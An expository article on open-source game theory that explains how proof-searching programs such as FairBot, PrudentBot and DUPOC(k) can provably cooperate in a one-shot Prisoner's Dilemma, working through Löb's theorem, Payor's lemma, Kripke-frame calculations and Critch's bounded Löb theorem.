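# Cooperation between AI agents that cannot feasibly be verified

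## What would two programs have to check before they cooperate?

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its newer branches deals with computer programs that read each other's source code before they act. Mathematicians have proved that some pairs of these programs cooperate where the standard theory predicts that both will refuse. But each program cooperates only after checking the other, and in some of the proven cases no real computer could finish the check. We need to know what the check consists of before we can discuss whether such programs really cooperate or only satisfy a formula that contains the word "cooperate".

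### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the following payoffs, with Player 1's first in each pair:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | (2,2) | (0,3) |
| Player 1 plays D | (3,0) | (1,1) |

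If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 whatever Player 2 does, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. The same is true for Player 2, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

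Critch requires that the payoff matrix already contain everything the players care about, including reputation, and the game is played only once. The argument for defection therefore holds even if a defector would ordinarily lose friends or face revenge.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces one argument for cooperating to Rapoport in the 1960s. Two perfectly rational players who know each other to be rational are in the same position, so they will make the same choice. Either both cooperate or both defect, and both do better if they cooperate. Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". The argument's weak point is its assumption that the other player reasons in the same way. A player who could read the other's decision procedure would not need to assume this.

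### Programs that read programs

In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing C or D. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, based the idea on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions for a computer and a file that other programs can read and compare.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a current formal definition of program equilibrium. It starts with a set of admissible programs, each of which halts and outputs C or D after reading any other. A pair of programs then determines a pair of actions, and the actions determine the payoffs, so choosing a program is a move in a larger game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning a pair of submitted programs such that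 neither player gains by submitting a different one.

The requirement that every program halt limits how programs can check each other. The obvious way for a program to find out what its opponent will do is to run it, but if both programs try this, each run starts another and neither program ever returns an answer. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by allowing only programs without loops, which always halt.

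For a long time, only theorists wrote such programs, and only on paper. Language models can now write them too. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* by having models submit code to play against one another.

The simplest programs ignore what they read. CooperateBot always plays C and DefectBot always plays D. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, since nothing a player submits will change what DefectBot does, and the best reply to a certain D is D. The open-source game therefore keeps the bad equilibrium of the original game. It also has new ones, and the oldest of these uses a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

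```
read the opponent's text
if it is identical to my own text: play C
otherwise: play D
```

McAfee and Howard both described this exact-copy program in the 1980s, before Tennenholtz named the equilibrium. Two copies of the program are in equilibrium. Their texts match, so both play C and each player gets 2. If Player 1 submits anything else, the texts differ and Player 2's program defects. Player 1 then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both of which are worse than 2.

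The check takes very little computation. A computer compares the two files from the start and stops at the first difference, so the work grows no faster than the length of the files. Identical programs in identical positions must give the same answer, so neither program has to predict what the other would do in general.

This is also why the check fails so easily. Critch points out that adding a single comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips, makes the exact-copy program defect. The altered program would behave exactly like the original, but the texts no longer match. Translating the program from Python into C++ has the same effect. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give a more realistic example of two charitable funds, each managed by an AI system. Both funds would do better if both gave to a common cause, but each system contains code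 for its own fund's projects, so the two texts could hardly be the same.

One can patch the program with a list of approved texts. Barasz and colleagues dislike this option, reasonably, since somebody other than the program has to decide in advance what belongs on the list. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in *Program Equilibrium*, consider comparing what the two programs do instead of comparing their texts. This would be a more sensible test, because many different texts define the same program, but they regard a general instruction for it as unrealistic in any practical programming language.

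We also can't tell much about the quality of the check from the fact that the programs are in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce every payoff pair that the players can reach by (possibly randomised) play, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure against an opponent trying to punish them, which is 1 in the game above. Mutual cooperation is therefore only one of many equilibrium results, and it is worth having because of how the programs reach it.

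### Proof in place of copying

A proof can show a player whether the other program will cooperate, even if the two programs' texts look nothing alike. A formal proof system consists of an exact language, axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite string of symbols in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Peano Arithmetic, the usual example, has axioms about whole numbers, but it can also express claims about programs, because one can code a program's text as a number and its working as a relation between numbers. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, rely on this to avoid depending on any one programming language.

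The programs use a system S, which may be Peano Arithmetic or some extension of it. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, not the number of lines. Critch explains that a three-line proof is not short if its first line would not fit on any physical computer. A program's budget k is the maximum proof length it will consider.

Mathematicians write ⊢ₖ φ to say, from outside S, that S has a proof of the statement φ with at most k symbols. The expression □ₖ φ is a sentence in the language of S itself, and it means that such a proof exists. Without this way to express bounded provability, a program could not prove anything about another program's proof searches.

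The purest agent of this kind is FairBot, from Barasz and colleagues. It cooperates exactly when S can prove, with a proof of any length, that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot is an idealised agent that nobody could run as an ordinary search. Against DefectBot there is no proof of cooperation to find, so a search through proofs of every length would never end.

Critch and colleagues define a version with a budget, DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

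```
search the proofs of at most k symbols
for one that the opponent plays C against DUPOC(k)
if there is one: play C
otherwise: play D
```

Its mirror image is CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
search the proofs of at most k symbols
for one that the opponent plays D against CUPOD(k)
if there is one: play D
otherwise: play C
```

The result can depend on the proof budget even when the opponent is completely transparent. Critch and colleagues set CUPOD(10) against DefectBot. DefectBot always defects, but no proof of this fits into ten symbols, so CUPOD(10) finds none, cooperates and gets 0. With a budget of a billion symbols, around 200,000 pages, the proof fits easily and CUPOD defects. DUPOC(k) can make the opposite mistake. It defects against CooperateBot if k is too small for the short proof that CooperateBot always plays C, and cooperates once k is large enough.

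DUPOC(k) has one property that holds for every budget and every opponent. An agent is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Assume that S is sound, meaning that everything S proves is true. The argument takes two lines:

- If DUPOC(k) plays C, then S has a proof that the opponent plays C against DUPOC(k).
- S is sound, so the opponent does play C, and the outcome (C,D) cannot occur.

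Swapping C and D gives the corresponding fact about CUPOD(k), which never defects against an opponent that cooperates.

The argument shows that DUPOC(k) is unexploitable, but not that it ever cooperates with anyone. DefectBot, which always defects, is unexploitable too. To be more useful than DefectBot, DUPOC(k) must also find proofs that suitable partners will cooperate, and its own definition seems to prevent this. When DUPOC(k) plays against a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither is instructed to go first. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, determines whether the required proof exists.

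DUPOC(k) defects when it finds no proof within its budget that the opponent cooperates. The opponent may still have cooperated, if the only proofs of this are longer than k. Duclaux and colleagues therefore distinguish three statements. The first is that S has no proof within the budget that the opponent cooperates, the second is that S has a proof within the budget that the opponent does not cooperate, and the third is that S has a proof that the search for a proof of cooperation will fail.

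### Checking a proof and finding one

The programs so far use the single word "search" for a step that can be much harder than comparing two files. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares problems of this sort to a large jigsaw puzzle. Putting the pieces together may take an unfeasible amount of time, but a look at the finished picture is enough to see whether they fit.

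Critch and colleagues accordingly describe two routines. The proof checker receives a finished string and a claim, and reports whether the string is a valid proof of the claim. They assume that this takes time proportional to the length of the proof. The proof search has no finished string to start from. In its simplest form it generates all strings up to k symbols in alphabetical order and passes each one to the checker. Every extra symbol of length multiplies the number of candidates by the size of the alphabet. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the number of strings 100 symbols long already has 170 digits. (Better search methods exist, and Critch and colleagues chose this one for its clarity.)

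The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* distinguishes problems that an efficient algorithm can solve in practice from intractable ones, which are solvable in principle but require resources that grow too fast, typically exponentially, to be available in practice. An exhaustive search for long proofs fits this description. DUPOC(k) always halts because there are finitely many strings of at most k symbols, so it satisfies the halting condition of the open-source game. But that condition doesn't limit running time, so a program can satisfy it even if it would take far too long to answer in practice.

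### Five things that "they cooperate" can mean

Suppose somebody reports that two programs, A and B, cooperate. The report can mean any of the following:

1. A and B both play C.
2. S has a proof that they both play C.
3. S has such a proof within the budget k of the program that is to act on it.
4. That program, on a machine that exists, finds the proof in feasible time and before it has to act.
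5. An outsider, such as the owner of one of the programs, can confirm that they both play C.

There is little reason to separate these checks when the two programs are exact copies, because comparing the files is enough for everyone. The checks differ once the programs rely on proofs.

If S is sound, anything it proves within the budget is true, but a true statement may have no proof that short. When the programs halt, S can prove what they played by recording their computations step by step. The record of an exhaustive search, though, is about as long as the search itself. Duclaux and colleagues point out that S can also prove that a given bounded search finds nothing, but that this proof may not fit within the same bound. So it may be provable that both programs play C, but only with a proof far too long for either program's budget.

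Critch and colleagues call cooperation legible when the other agent can verify it within its own budget. DUPOC(k) cooperates only when its partner's cooperation is legible in this sense. It will defect against a partner whose code is too tangled to verify, even if that partner is about to cooperate.

A proof can exist without a program finding it in time. As a mathematical object, DUPOC(k) plays C whenever a suitable proof of at most k symbols exists, because its exhaustive search misses nothing. But a computer running it may still be searching when it has to act. Its owner could sensibly add a time limit after which the program defects, but that would make it a different program, and a theorem about DUPOC(k) would not automatically apply to it. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether bounded programs "really" cooperate comes from switching between the mathematical object and the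 running process.

An outsider may find it easier or harder than the programs do to establish what will happen in a match. Duclaux and colleagues derive the results of several matches as theorems and check them in Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. Some of these theorems cover every budget at once, which no number of runs could do. Someone who has such a theorem knows what the programs will play without waiting for them to search. But someone without access to the source code may be unable to confirm anything beforehand, even if the two programs have verified each other in a second.

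### Before the act and after it

All this effort goes into knowing in advance what a program will do. Finding out afterwards is usually easy. Once both programs have acted, one looks at the actions, or at payoffs of 2 and 2, and no proof is necessary. (There are exceptions, when a defection leaves no visible trace.)

The best-known explanation of cooperation is that when the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did last time. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the "grim trigger" strategy, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. Let each round count γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1. With the payoffs used here, permanent cooperation is worth 2/(1−γ). A player who defects at once gets 3 in that round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + γ/(1−γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is ½ or more. The players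 have to remember earlier rounds and expect to meet again, but they do not need to read each other's code or prove anything about it.

A one-shot game has no later round, so by the time a player can observe a defection, the loss has already happened. Some important games are one-shot; Conitzer and Oesterheld mention nuclear war. The outcome also doesn't show how each program would have acted against a different opponent, so that has to be read from the code. Two CooperateBots produce (C,C), and so would two DUPOCs that had found their proofs, so an observer who sees only the actions cannot tell the pairs apart. Yet against DefectBot, a CooperateBot gets 0 and a DUPOC gets 1.

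Suppose two programs both play C, and S has a proof of this that fits within their budgets. Finding the proof is intractable, however, so neither program could complete the check before it has to act, on any machine its owner could obtain. Have these programs cooperated in the sense that made cooperation between programs worth wanting, or has someone only proved a theorem about their source code?

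## Can agents be proved to cooperate if they could never run?

A FairBot that searched for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA) would never defect against DefectBot, because its search would never end. A better program would not solve this in general, because no program can decide for every sentence whether PA proves it.

Barasz and colleagues avoid the problem by defining an agent as a formula of arithmetic with one blank. Putting the opponent's code number into the blank produces a sentence about whole numbers. The agent cooperates if the sentence is true and defects if it is false. FairBot's move against a given opponent is then a mathematical fact even if nobody ever works it out, like whether some enormous number is prime.

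### Löb's theorem

Write □φ, without a subscript, for the sentence of PA which means that PA has a proof of φ of some length or other. Löb's theorem is:

> If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Bailitis (2024) traces the theorem to Leon Henkin's 1952 question of whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Georg Kreisel answered in 1953 that this depends on how one expresses provability, and in 1955 Löb showed that such a sentence is provable if the notion of provability is suitably strong.

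The sentence □φ → φ means that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who trusts PA will believe this about every φ, but by Löb's theorem, PA can prove it only for those φ that it proves anyway. If φ is a contradiction, written ⊥, then □⊥ → ⊥ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. So if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

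The proof uses three rules:

- **Necessitation:** if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- **Distribution:** PA proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- **Iteration:** PA proves □φ → □□φ.

It also needs a sentence ψ that refers to itself. A standard construction, the diagonal lemma, supplies a ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Now assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of these lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), by the choice of ψ
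2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by necessitation and distribution
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by distribution
4. □ψ → □□ψ, by iteration
5. □ψ → □φ, from 3 and 4
6. □ψ → φ, from 5 and the assumption
7. ψ, because line 6 is equivalent to ψ
8. □ψ, by necessitation
9. φ, from 6 and 8

### Two FairBots

Take two FairBots, possibly in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "the first plays C against the second" and B the sentence "the second plays C against the first". By the definition of FairBot, PA proves that A is equivalent to □B and that B is equivalent to □A. Barasz and colleagues, who credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, then argue as follows:

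1. □A → B and □B → A, by definition
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from 1
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from 2 and 3
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem

Both FairBots cooperate, and PA proves it. Line 4 expresses only that each one's cooperation depends on a proof of the other's, which is what Löb's theorem requires. The proof therefore uses the same dependence that seemed to prevent either FairBot from ever starting.

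Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection between two FairBots by showing that there is a proof of cooperation. Without such a proof, both would defect, which is why mutual defection also seems compatible with their definitions. The same argument can also prove defection. If an idealised agent defects when PA proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, the same five lines with D in place of C show that two of these agents defect against each other.

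The two FairBots need not even use the same proof system, as long as both systems contain a common part in which the argument above works. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and they still cooperate. But the second FairBot relies on a false axiom, so the argument that FairBot is unexploitable doesn't apply to it. An opponent that plays C if and only if PA is inconsistent will always defect, but this FairBot's system proves that the opponent cooperates, so the FairBot plays C and gets 0.

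### A shorter proof

James Payor found a lemma that can replace Löb's theorem here:

> If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Its proof has six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology
2. □x → □(□x → x), by necessitation and distribution
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption
4. □x → x, from 2 and 3
5. □(□x → x), by necessitation
6. x, from 3 and 5

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains this by letting x mean that everyone in a group cooperates. Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the limited sense that it will cooperate if there is a proof that it will. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it is trustworthy. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch applies the lemma to three agents, each with its own proof system. Each agent cooperates if its system proves the group trustworthy, and it follows that all three cooperate.

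This proof doesn't use the self-referential sentence ψ or the iteration rule. Critch counts about six lines of logic in it, compared with about eighteen in a proof of group cooperation that has to establish Löb's theorem first.

With two players and unlimited proofs, agents of Payor's kind behave the same as FairBot. The two-player version plays C when PA proves "if there is a proof that I play C, then my opponent plays C". A commenter on Critch's post shows that this condition is equivalent to the existence of a proof that the opponent plays C, which is FairBot's condition. *Is there only one FairBot?* lists this among several definitions that describe the same agent. In this setting, Payor's lemma therefore gives a better proof about FairBot and doesn't produce a new agent.

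One objection to the Löbian argument in the same discussion is that agents should cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it, and that Löb's theorem models this reasoning poorly. That may be right, but if both conditions pick out the same agent, the objection is to our explanation of the agent's behavior and gives no reason to expect the agent to act differently.

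If PA is consistent, it never proves that an unlimited search for a proof in PA will fail, whatever the search is for. This answers another commenter's worry that Payor's condition is self-destructive. The worry was that if PA proved there is no proof of x, □x → x would hold trivially because its premise is false, and everybody would cooperate because PA had proved that no proof of cooperation exists. But if PA proved ¬□x, it would also prove □x → x, then x by Löb's theorem, and then □x, which contradicts ¬□x.

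### PrudentBot and the stronger system

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues don't count this in FairBot's favor. They compare it to a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate into something much nastier, but it won't, whatever the person does. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, and nobody thinks the person should infect their friends to repay the virus. Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is silly, but it shows that unconditional "cooperation" need not create any reason to reciprocate. Caring about the virus's welfare would change the payoffs, and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

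Their improved agent is PrudentBot:

```
if PA proves that the opponent plays C against PrudentBot
and PA+1 proves that the opponent plays D against DefectBot: play C
otherwise: play D
```

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test. It plays C against DefectBot, so PA+1, if sound, cannot prove that it plays D. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3.

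FairBot should pass the test because it defects against DefectBot, but proving this is difficult. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA already proves that DefectBot defects, so such a proof would make PA inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to "PA is consistent", which PA cannot prove but PA+1 has as an axiom.

PA can also confirm that PA+1 has this proof, so the DefectBot test can be removed from PrudentBot's definition in a match with FairBot. PrudentBot then cooperates exactly if PA proves that FairBot does, and the five-line argument applies again, as it does to two PrudentBots. If PrudentBot used PA for both of its checks, neither FairBot nor another PrudentBot would pass, and PrudentBot would defect against both.

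The payoffs to the agent on the left are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent must consider how its opponent plays against some third party, such as DefectBot, if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. Suppose an agent considers only what can be proved about its opponent's move against it. If PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. The agent then cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

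PrudentBot can still fail to cooperate with a willing partner. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that plays C when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent plays C. This agent is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy. But proving that it defects against DefectBot requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore defects against it, and each gets 1. Using PA+2 for this proof would fix this case, and in general a stronger system allows cooperation with more agents. But Barasz and colleagues state, with only a sketch of a proof, that every agent of their kind that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with some sufficiently "slow" relative of FairBot. Only a still stronger system can prove that this relative cooperates. So agents can fail to recognise each other's cooperation even with no limit on proof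 length.

### Computing a match from outside

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent moves against it and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. One can write its whole rule as a formula in provability logic, the logic of the symbol □. The exact-copy program is not a modal agent, because it can treat two opponents differently even if PA proves that they behave identically.

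An outsider can work out what two modal agents do without searching for a single proof. The method uses Kripke semantics, which interprets □ by means of "possible worlds". For matches between modal agents it is enough to take worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with these rules:

- □φ is true in a world if φ is true in every lower-numbered world.
- World 0 has no worlds below it, so every sentence that starts with □ is true there, even □⊥.
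- PA proves a sentence about a match if it is true in every world. PA+1 proves it if it is true in every world from 1 upwards.
- The sentence is actually true if it is true in all sufficiently high worlds.

World 0 is a scenario in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. We don't believe PA is inconsistent, but PA cannot rule it out, so a proof in PA has to cover this scenario.

Now take PrudentBot against FairBot. Their definitions become four equations:

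- G, "FairBot plays C against DefectBot", equals □⊥.
- T, "FairBot passes the DefectBot test", equals □(¬□⊥ → ¬G).
- F, "FairBot plays C against PrudentBot", equals □P.
- P, "PrudentBot plays C against FairBot", equals □F ∧ T.

| World | G | T | F | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |

In world 0 everything after a □ counts as proved, so all four sentences are true. In world 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false in world 0, so G is false. T is true in world 1 because it only requires ¬□⊥ → ¬G to be true in world 0, and it is, since ¬□⊥ is false there. P and F are true in world 0, so □P and □F are true in world 1, which makes F and P true there. All four sentences have the same truth values in world 2 as in world 1.

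The values won't change in higher worlds either. Once □φ is false in some world, it is false in every higher one, so each boxed sentence can switch only once, from true to false. The values in each world also determine the values in the next, so if two neighbouring worlds agree about all the boxed sentences, all higher worlds agree with them. A match with m boxed sentences therefore settles by world m. P and F are true in every world, so PA proves that PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. G is false from world 1 onwards, so FairBot defects against DefectBot, which PA+1 can prove but PA cannot.

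The table also shows what goes wrong if PrudentBot uses PA for both checks. T is then □¬G. Since G is true in world 0, T is false in world 1, and so is P. F is therefore false in world 2, and both agents defect from there on. One world in which PA is inconsistent is enough to prevent cooperation, and moving to PA+1 in effect leaves that world out of the test.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* retells this kind of proof with days in place of worlds. FairBot becomes an unforgiving player that defects today if its opponent defected on any earlier day, like the grim trigger strategy in a repeated game. Two such players never defect, because neither can defect first. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* instead treats the worlds as levels of imagination, in which I imagine you and you imagine me. Its author finds that the proof from Payor's condition goes two worlds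 deep and the Löbian proof four, and thinks that two is closer to how people reason. Since the two conditions describe the same agent, the difference in depth makes one proof easier to follow but doesn't make the agent easier to run.

### How much this establishes

Two of the 2014 paper's authors wrote a program to do these calculations and used it to check the paper's results. An outsider can therefore quickly confirm that two FairBots cooperate, even though nobody could run either FairBot against every possible opponent. The theorems establish three of the five things that "they cooperate" can mean: that both agents play C, that PA proves it, and that an outsider can confirm it. They don't limit the length of the proof that an agent would have to find.

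One could build a searcher that tries every proof in turn and stops if it finds the one it is looking for. Two such searchers would eventually find their proofs and cooperate. Against DefectBot, however, a searcher's owner could never tell whether the search was endless or just long.

The agents could use the outsider's method themselves if each received its opponent's modal formula. But the formula is a summary of how the opponent behaves, and someone has to establish that the opponent's code matches it before the Kripke calculation starts.

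Results about modal agents also don't necessarily hold for other programs. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with any agent that provably cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, but a program that cooperates only with exact copies of FairBot gets 3 against it, while JustBot gets 0. PrudentBot also isn't the best agent to submit against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot and PrudentBot gets 1.

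Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They note that their results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and that even finite versions of their agents might need intractably long computations. In their view, the theorems show that a better decision theory is possible but leave open whether it is practical.

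In the 2014 version of their paper, Barasz and colleagues called their replacement of programs by formulas a "bait-and-switch". They defended it by saying that bounded versions of Löb's theorem were well known, and claimed that with the right parameters all the theorems would hold for algorithms too. They backed away from this claim in an April 2021 revision, noting that bounded analogues of the paper's results "have yet to be proved". By then Critch had published a bounded form of Löb's theorem and applied it to bounded agents, so the note matters most for agents like PrudentBot, which also need a proof that some other search fails.

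Formal verification by computer does not by itself fill this gap. Duclaux and colleagues mention an earlier formalisation that used unbounded provability and therefore contained no proof lengths. Checking every line of such a formalisation would not show how many symbols a FairBot would have to search through before it could cooperate.

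## Does cooperation survive when proofs must be short?

With a proof budget, FairBot becomes DUPOC(k), a program that always halts. One would also expect it to stop cooperating with its own copy. DUPOC(k) plays C against itself only if it first finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that DUPOC(k) plays C against itself. That proof would apparently have to show that the other copy finds a proof, which shows that the first copy finds a proof, and so on without end. An endless proof cannot fit into k symbols, so both searches should fail and both programs should defect.

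Almost everybody who meets the problem reasons like this. Critch and colleagues asked a total of around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several presentations. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect. Critch had reported in 2016 that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked all either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. These are informal counts, not a controlled survey, but the people asked were unusually well prepared for the question.

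Two other arguments that DUPOC(k) plays D against itself also fail. The first works backwards through smaller budgets, the way one works backwards from the last round of a repeated game. But DUPOC(k) searches for a proof about DUPOC(k), never about a program with a smaller budget, so there is no smaller case to reduce the problem to. The second is that C and D both look consistent, so no proof can decide between them and the program falls back on D. But a program that halts has exactly one output, and a short enough proof either exists or doesn't. The fact that both outputs look consistent doesn't show that there is no such proof.

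Löb's theorem shows that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, but some readers doubted that the theorem would help when proofs must be short. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reports that they objected to the infinitary methods of the FairBot results and worried that not all of them would carry over to finite computations. Critch, who worked at MIRI, had the same worry. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, he compares self-reference to a fractal image, which can contain smaller copies of itself only if it has infinite precision.

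His technical objection concerns the premise of Löb's theorem. Let p be the sentence "DUPOC(k) plays C against itself". The theorem applies only if S proves □p → p, where □p allows a proof of any length. But DUPOC(k) ignores proofs longer than k, so its code only supports the weaker statement □ₖp → p, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* he adds that several people expected the bounded result to hold, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof. He also says that things are sometimes hard to write up because they are false.

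Critch posted a proof of this in 2016, and the journal version appeared in 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*.

### Löb's theorem with a budget

The new theorem is called "parametric" because it is about a formula p(k) that depends on a number k, rather than a single sentence. For DUPOC, p(k) is the statement "DUPOC(k) plays C against itself", which covers every budget k.

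The theorem also has to account for how many symbols S needs to check a proof in its own language. If S has an n-symbol proof of some statement, it can also prove that this proof exists by confirming each step. This second proof is longer, and the proof expansion function e(n) gives the most symbols it can need. Critch allows e to be any increasing computable function. Critch and colleagues take it to be linear, e(n) = e*·n for some constant e*, because a computer can check realistic formal proofs in time proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues restate the theorem with a polynomial e.

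Write lg k for the base-2 logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of binary digits in k. S can write down the number k with some fixed multiple of lg k symbols. Write □{f(k)} for bounded provability when the budget is f(k) instead of k. With a linear checking cost, the theorem is:

> Let f be an increasing computable function that eventually exceeds every multiple of lg k. If S proves □{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all k above some k₁, then there is a threshold k₂ such that S proves p(k) for all k above k₂.

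For a general checking cost, f(k) must eventually exceed e(c·lg k) for every constant c. Under the premise, p(k) is self-fulfilling, meaning that it is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols.

Read literally, the notation in the 2022 paper only requires f(k) to exceed some positive multiple of lg k, which is too weak a condition. Every proof of p(k) ends with p(k), which contains the number k. If f(k) is a tiny fraction of lg k, no such proof can fit into f(k) symbols, and S can prove this. The premise then holds trivially for every formula, including false ones. The applications are unaffected because they use f(k) = k or f(k) = k/2, and both exceed every multiple of lg k for large enough k.

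### What each step of the proof costs

The proof follows that of the ordinary theorem, with an added count of the symbols used. It needs a second, smaller bound g(k), which must also eventually exceed every multiple of lg k, while e*·g(k) must stay well below f(k). If f(k) = k, then g(k) = √k works.

The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) that S proves equivalent to □{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k). For DUPOC, ψ(k) means roughly "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, the programs cooperate". Let c be a constant large enough to cover all the minor additions to proof length.

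1. S proves ψ(k) → (□{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)) for all k at once. This proof has a fixed length.
2. Inserting a particular k gives a proof of that case with at most c·lg k symbols, and S can verify this.
3. Assume that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
4. Joined to the proof from step 2, it gives a proof of □{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k), with at most g(k) + c·lg k symbols.
5. Checking the assumed proof line by line gives a proof of □{g(k)} ψ(k), with at most e*·g(k) symbols.
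6. Steps 4 and 5 together give a proof of p(k), with at most (1 + e*)·g(k) + c·lg k symbols.
7. For large k, this is less than f(k), so p(k) follows by the premise of the theorem.
8. S has now proved that, for all large k, p(k) holds if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. But this is ψ(k) itself. The proof again has a fixed length.
9. Inserting a particular k gives a proof of ψ(k) with at most c·lg k symbols. For large k, this is less than g(k), so the assumption in step 3 is true.
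10. p(k) follows from steps 8 and 9.

The size of k matters only in step 7, which requires g(k) to be small compared with f(k), and in step 9, which requires g(k) to be large compared with lg k. The condition on f ensures that some g meets both requirements.

The total stays below the budget because S proves one general statement about every k, and applying it to a particular k adds only the symbols needed to write out k's digits. S doesn't have to describe a search through all the proofs of up to k symbols. Doubling k adds one binary digit, so the proof grows by at most a fixed number of symbols, while DUPOC's budget doubles. The budget therefore exceeds the proof's length once k is large enough, however long the general proof is.

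The argument about endless regress fails for a related reason. In the proof, S only has to check one assumed proof, in step 5. Because ψ(k) refers to itself, the proof does not have to follow each program's reasoning about the other through every level.

### Programs against their own copies

To apply the theorem to DUPOC, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) plays C against DUPOC(k)" and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DUPOC's exhaustive search finds it and the program plays C. S can prove this for all k from the program's code, so the premise holds. So for every k above some threshold, S proves that the copies cooperate. Since S is sound, they do cooperate, and each gets 2.

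The pair is also a program equilibrium. If one player switches to a program that defects, DUPOC(k) defects too, and that player gets 1. If the new program cooperates, the player gets at most 2.

For CUPOD, let p(k) be the claim that CUPOD(k) plays D against CUPOD(k). If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, CUPOD(k) finds it and plays D. So p(k) is also self-fulfilling, and when k is above some threshold, two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other.

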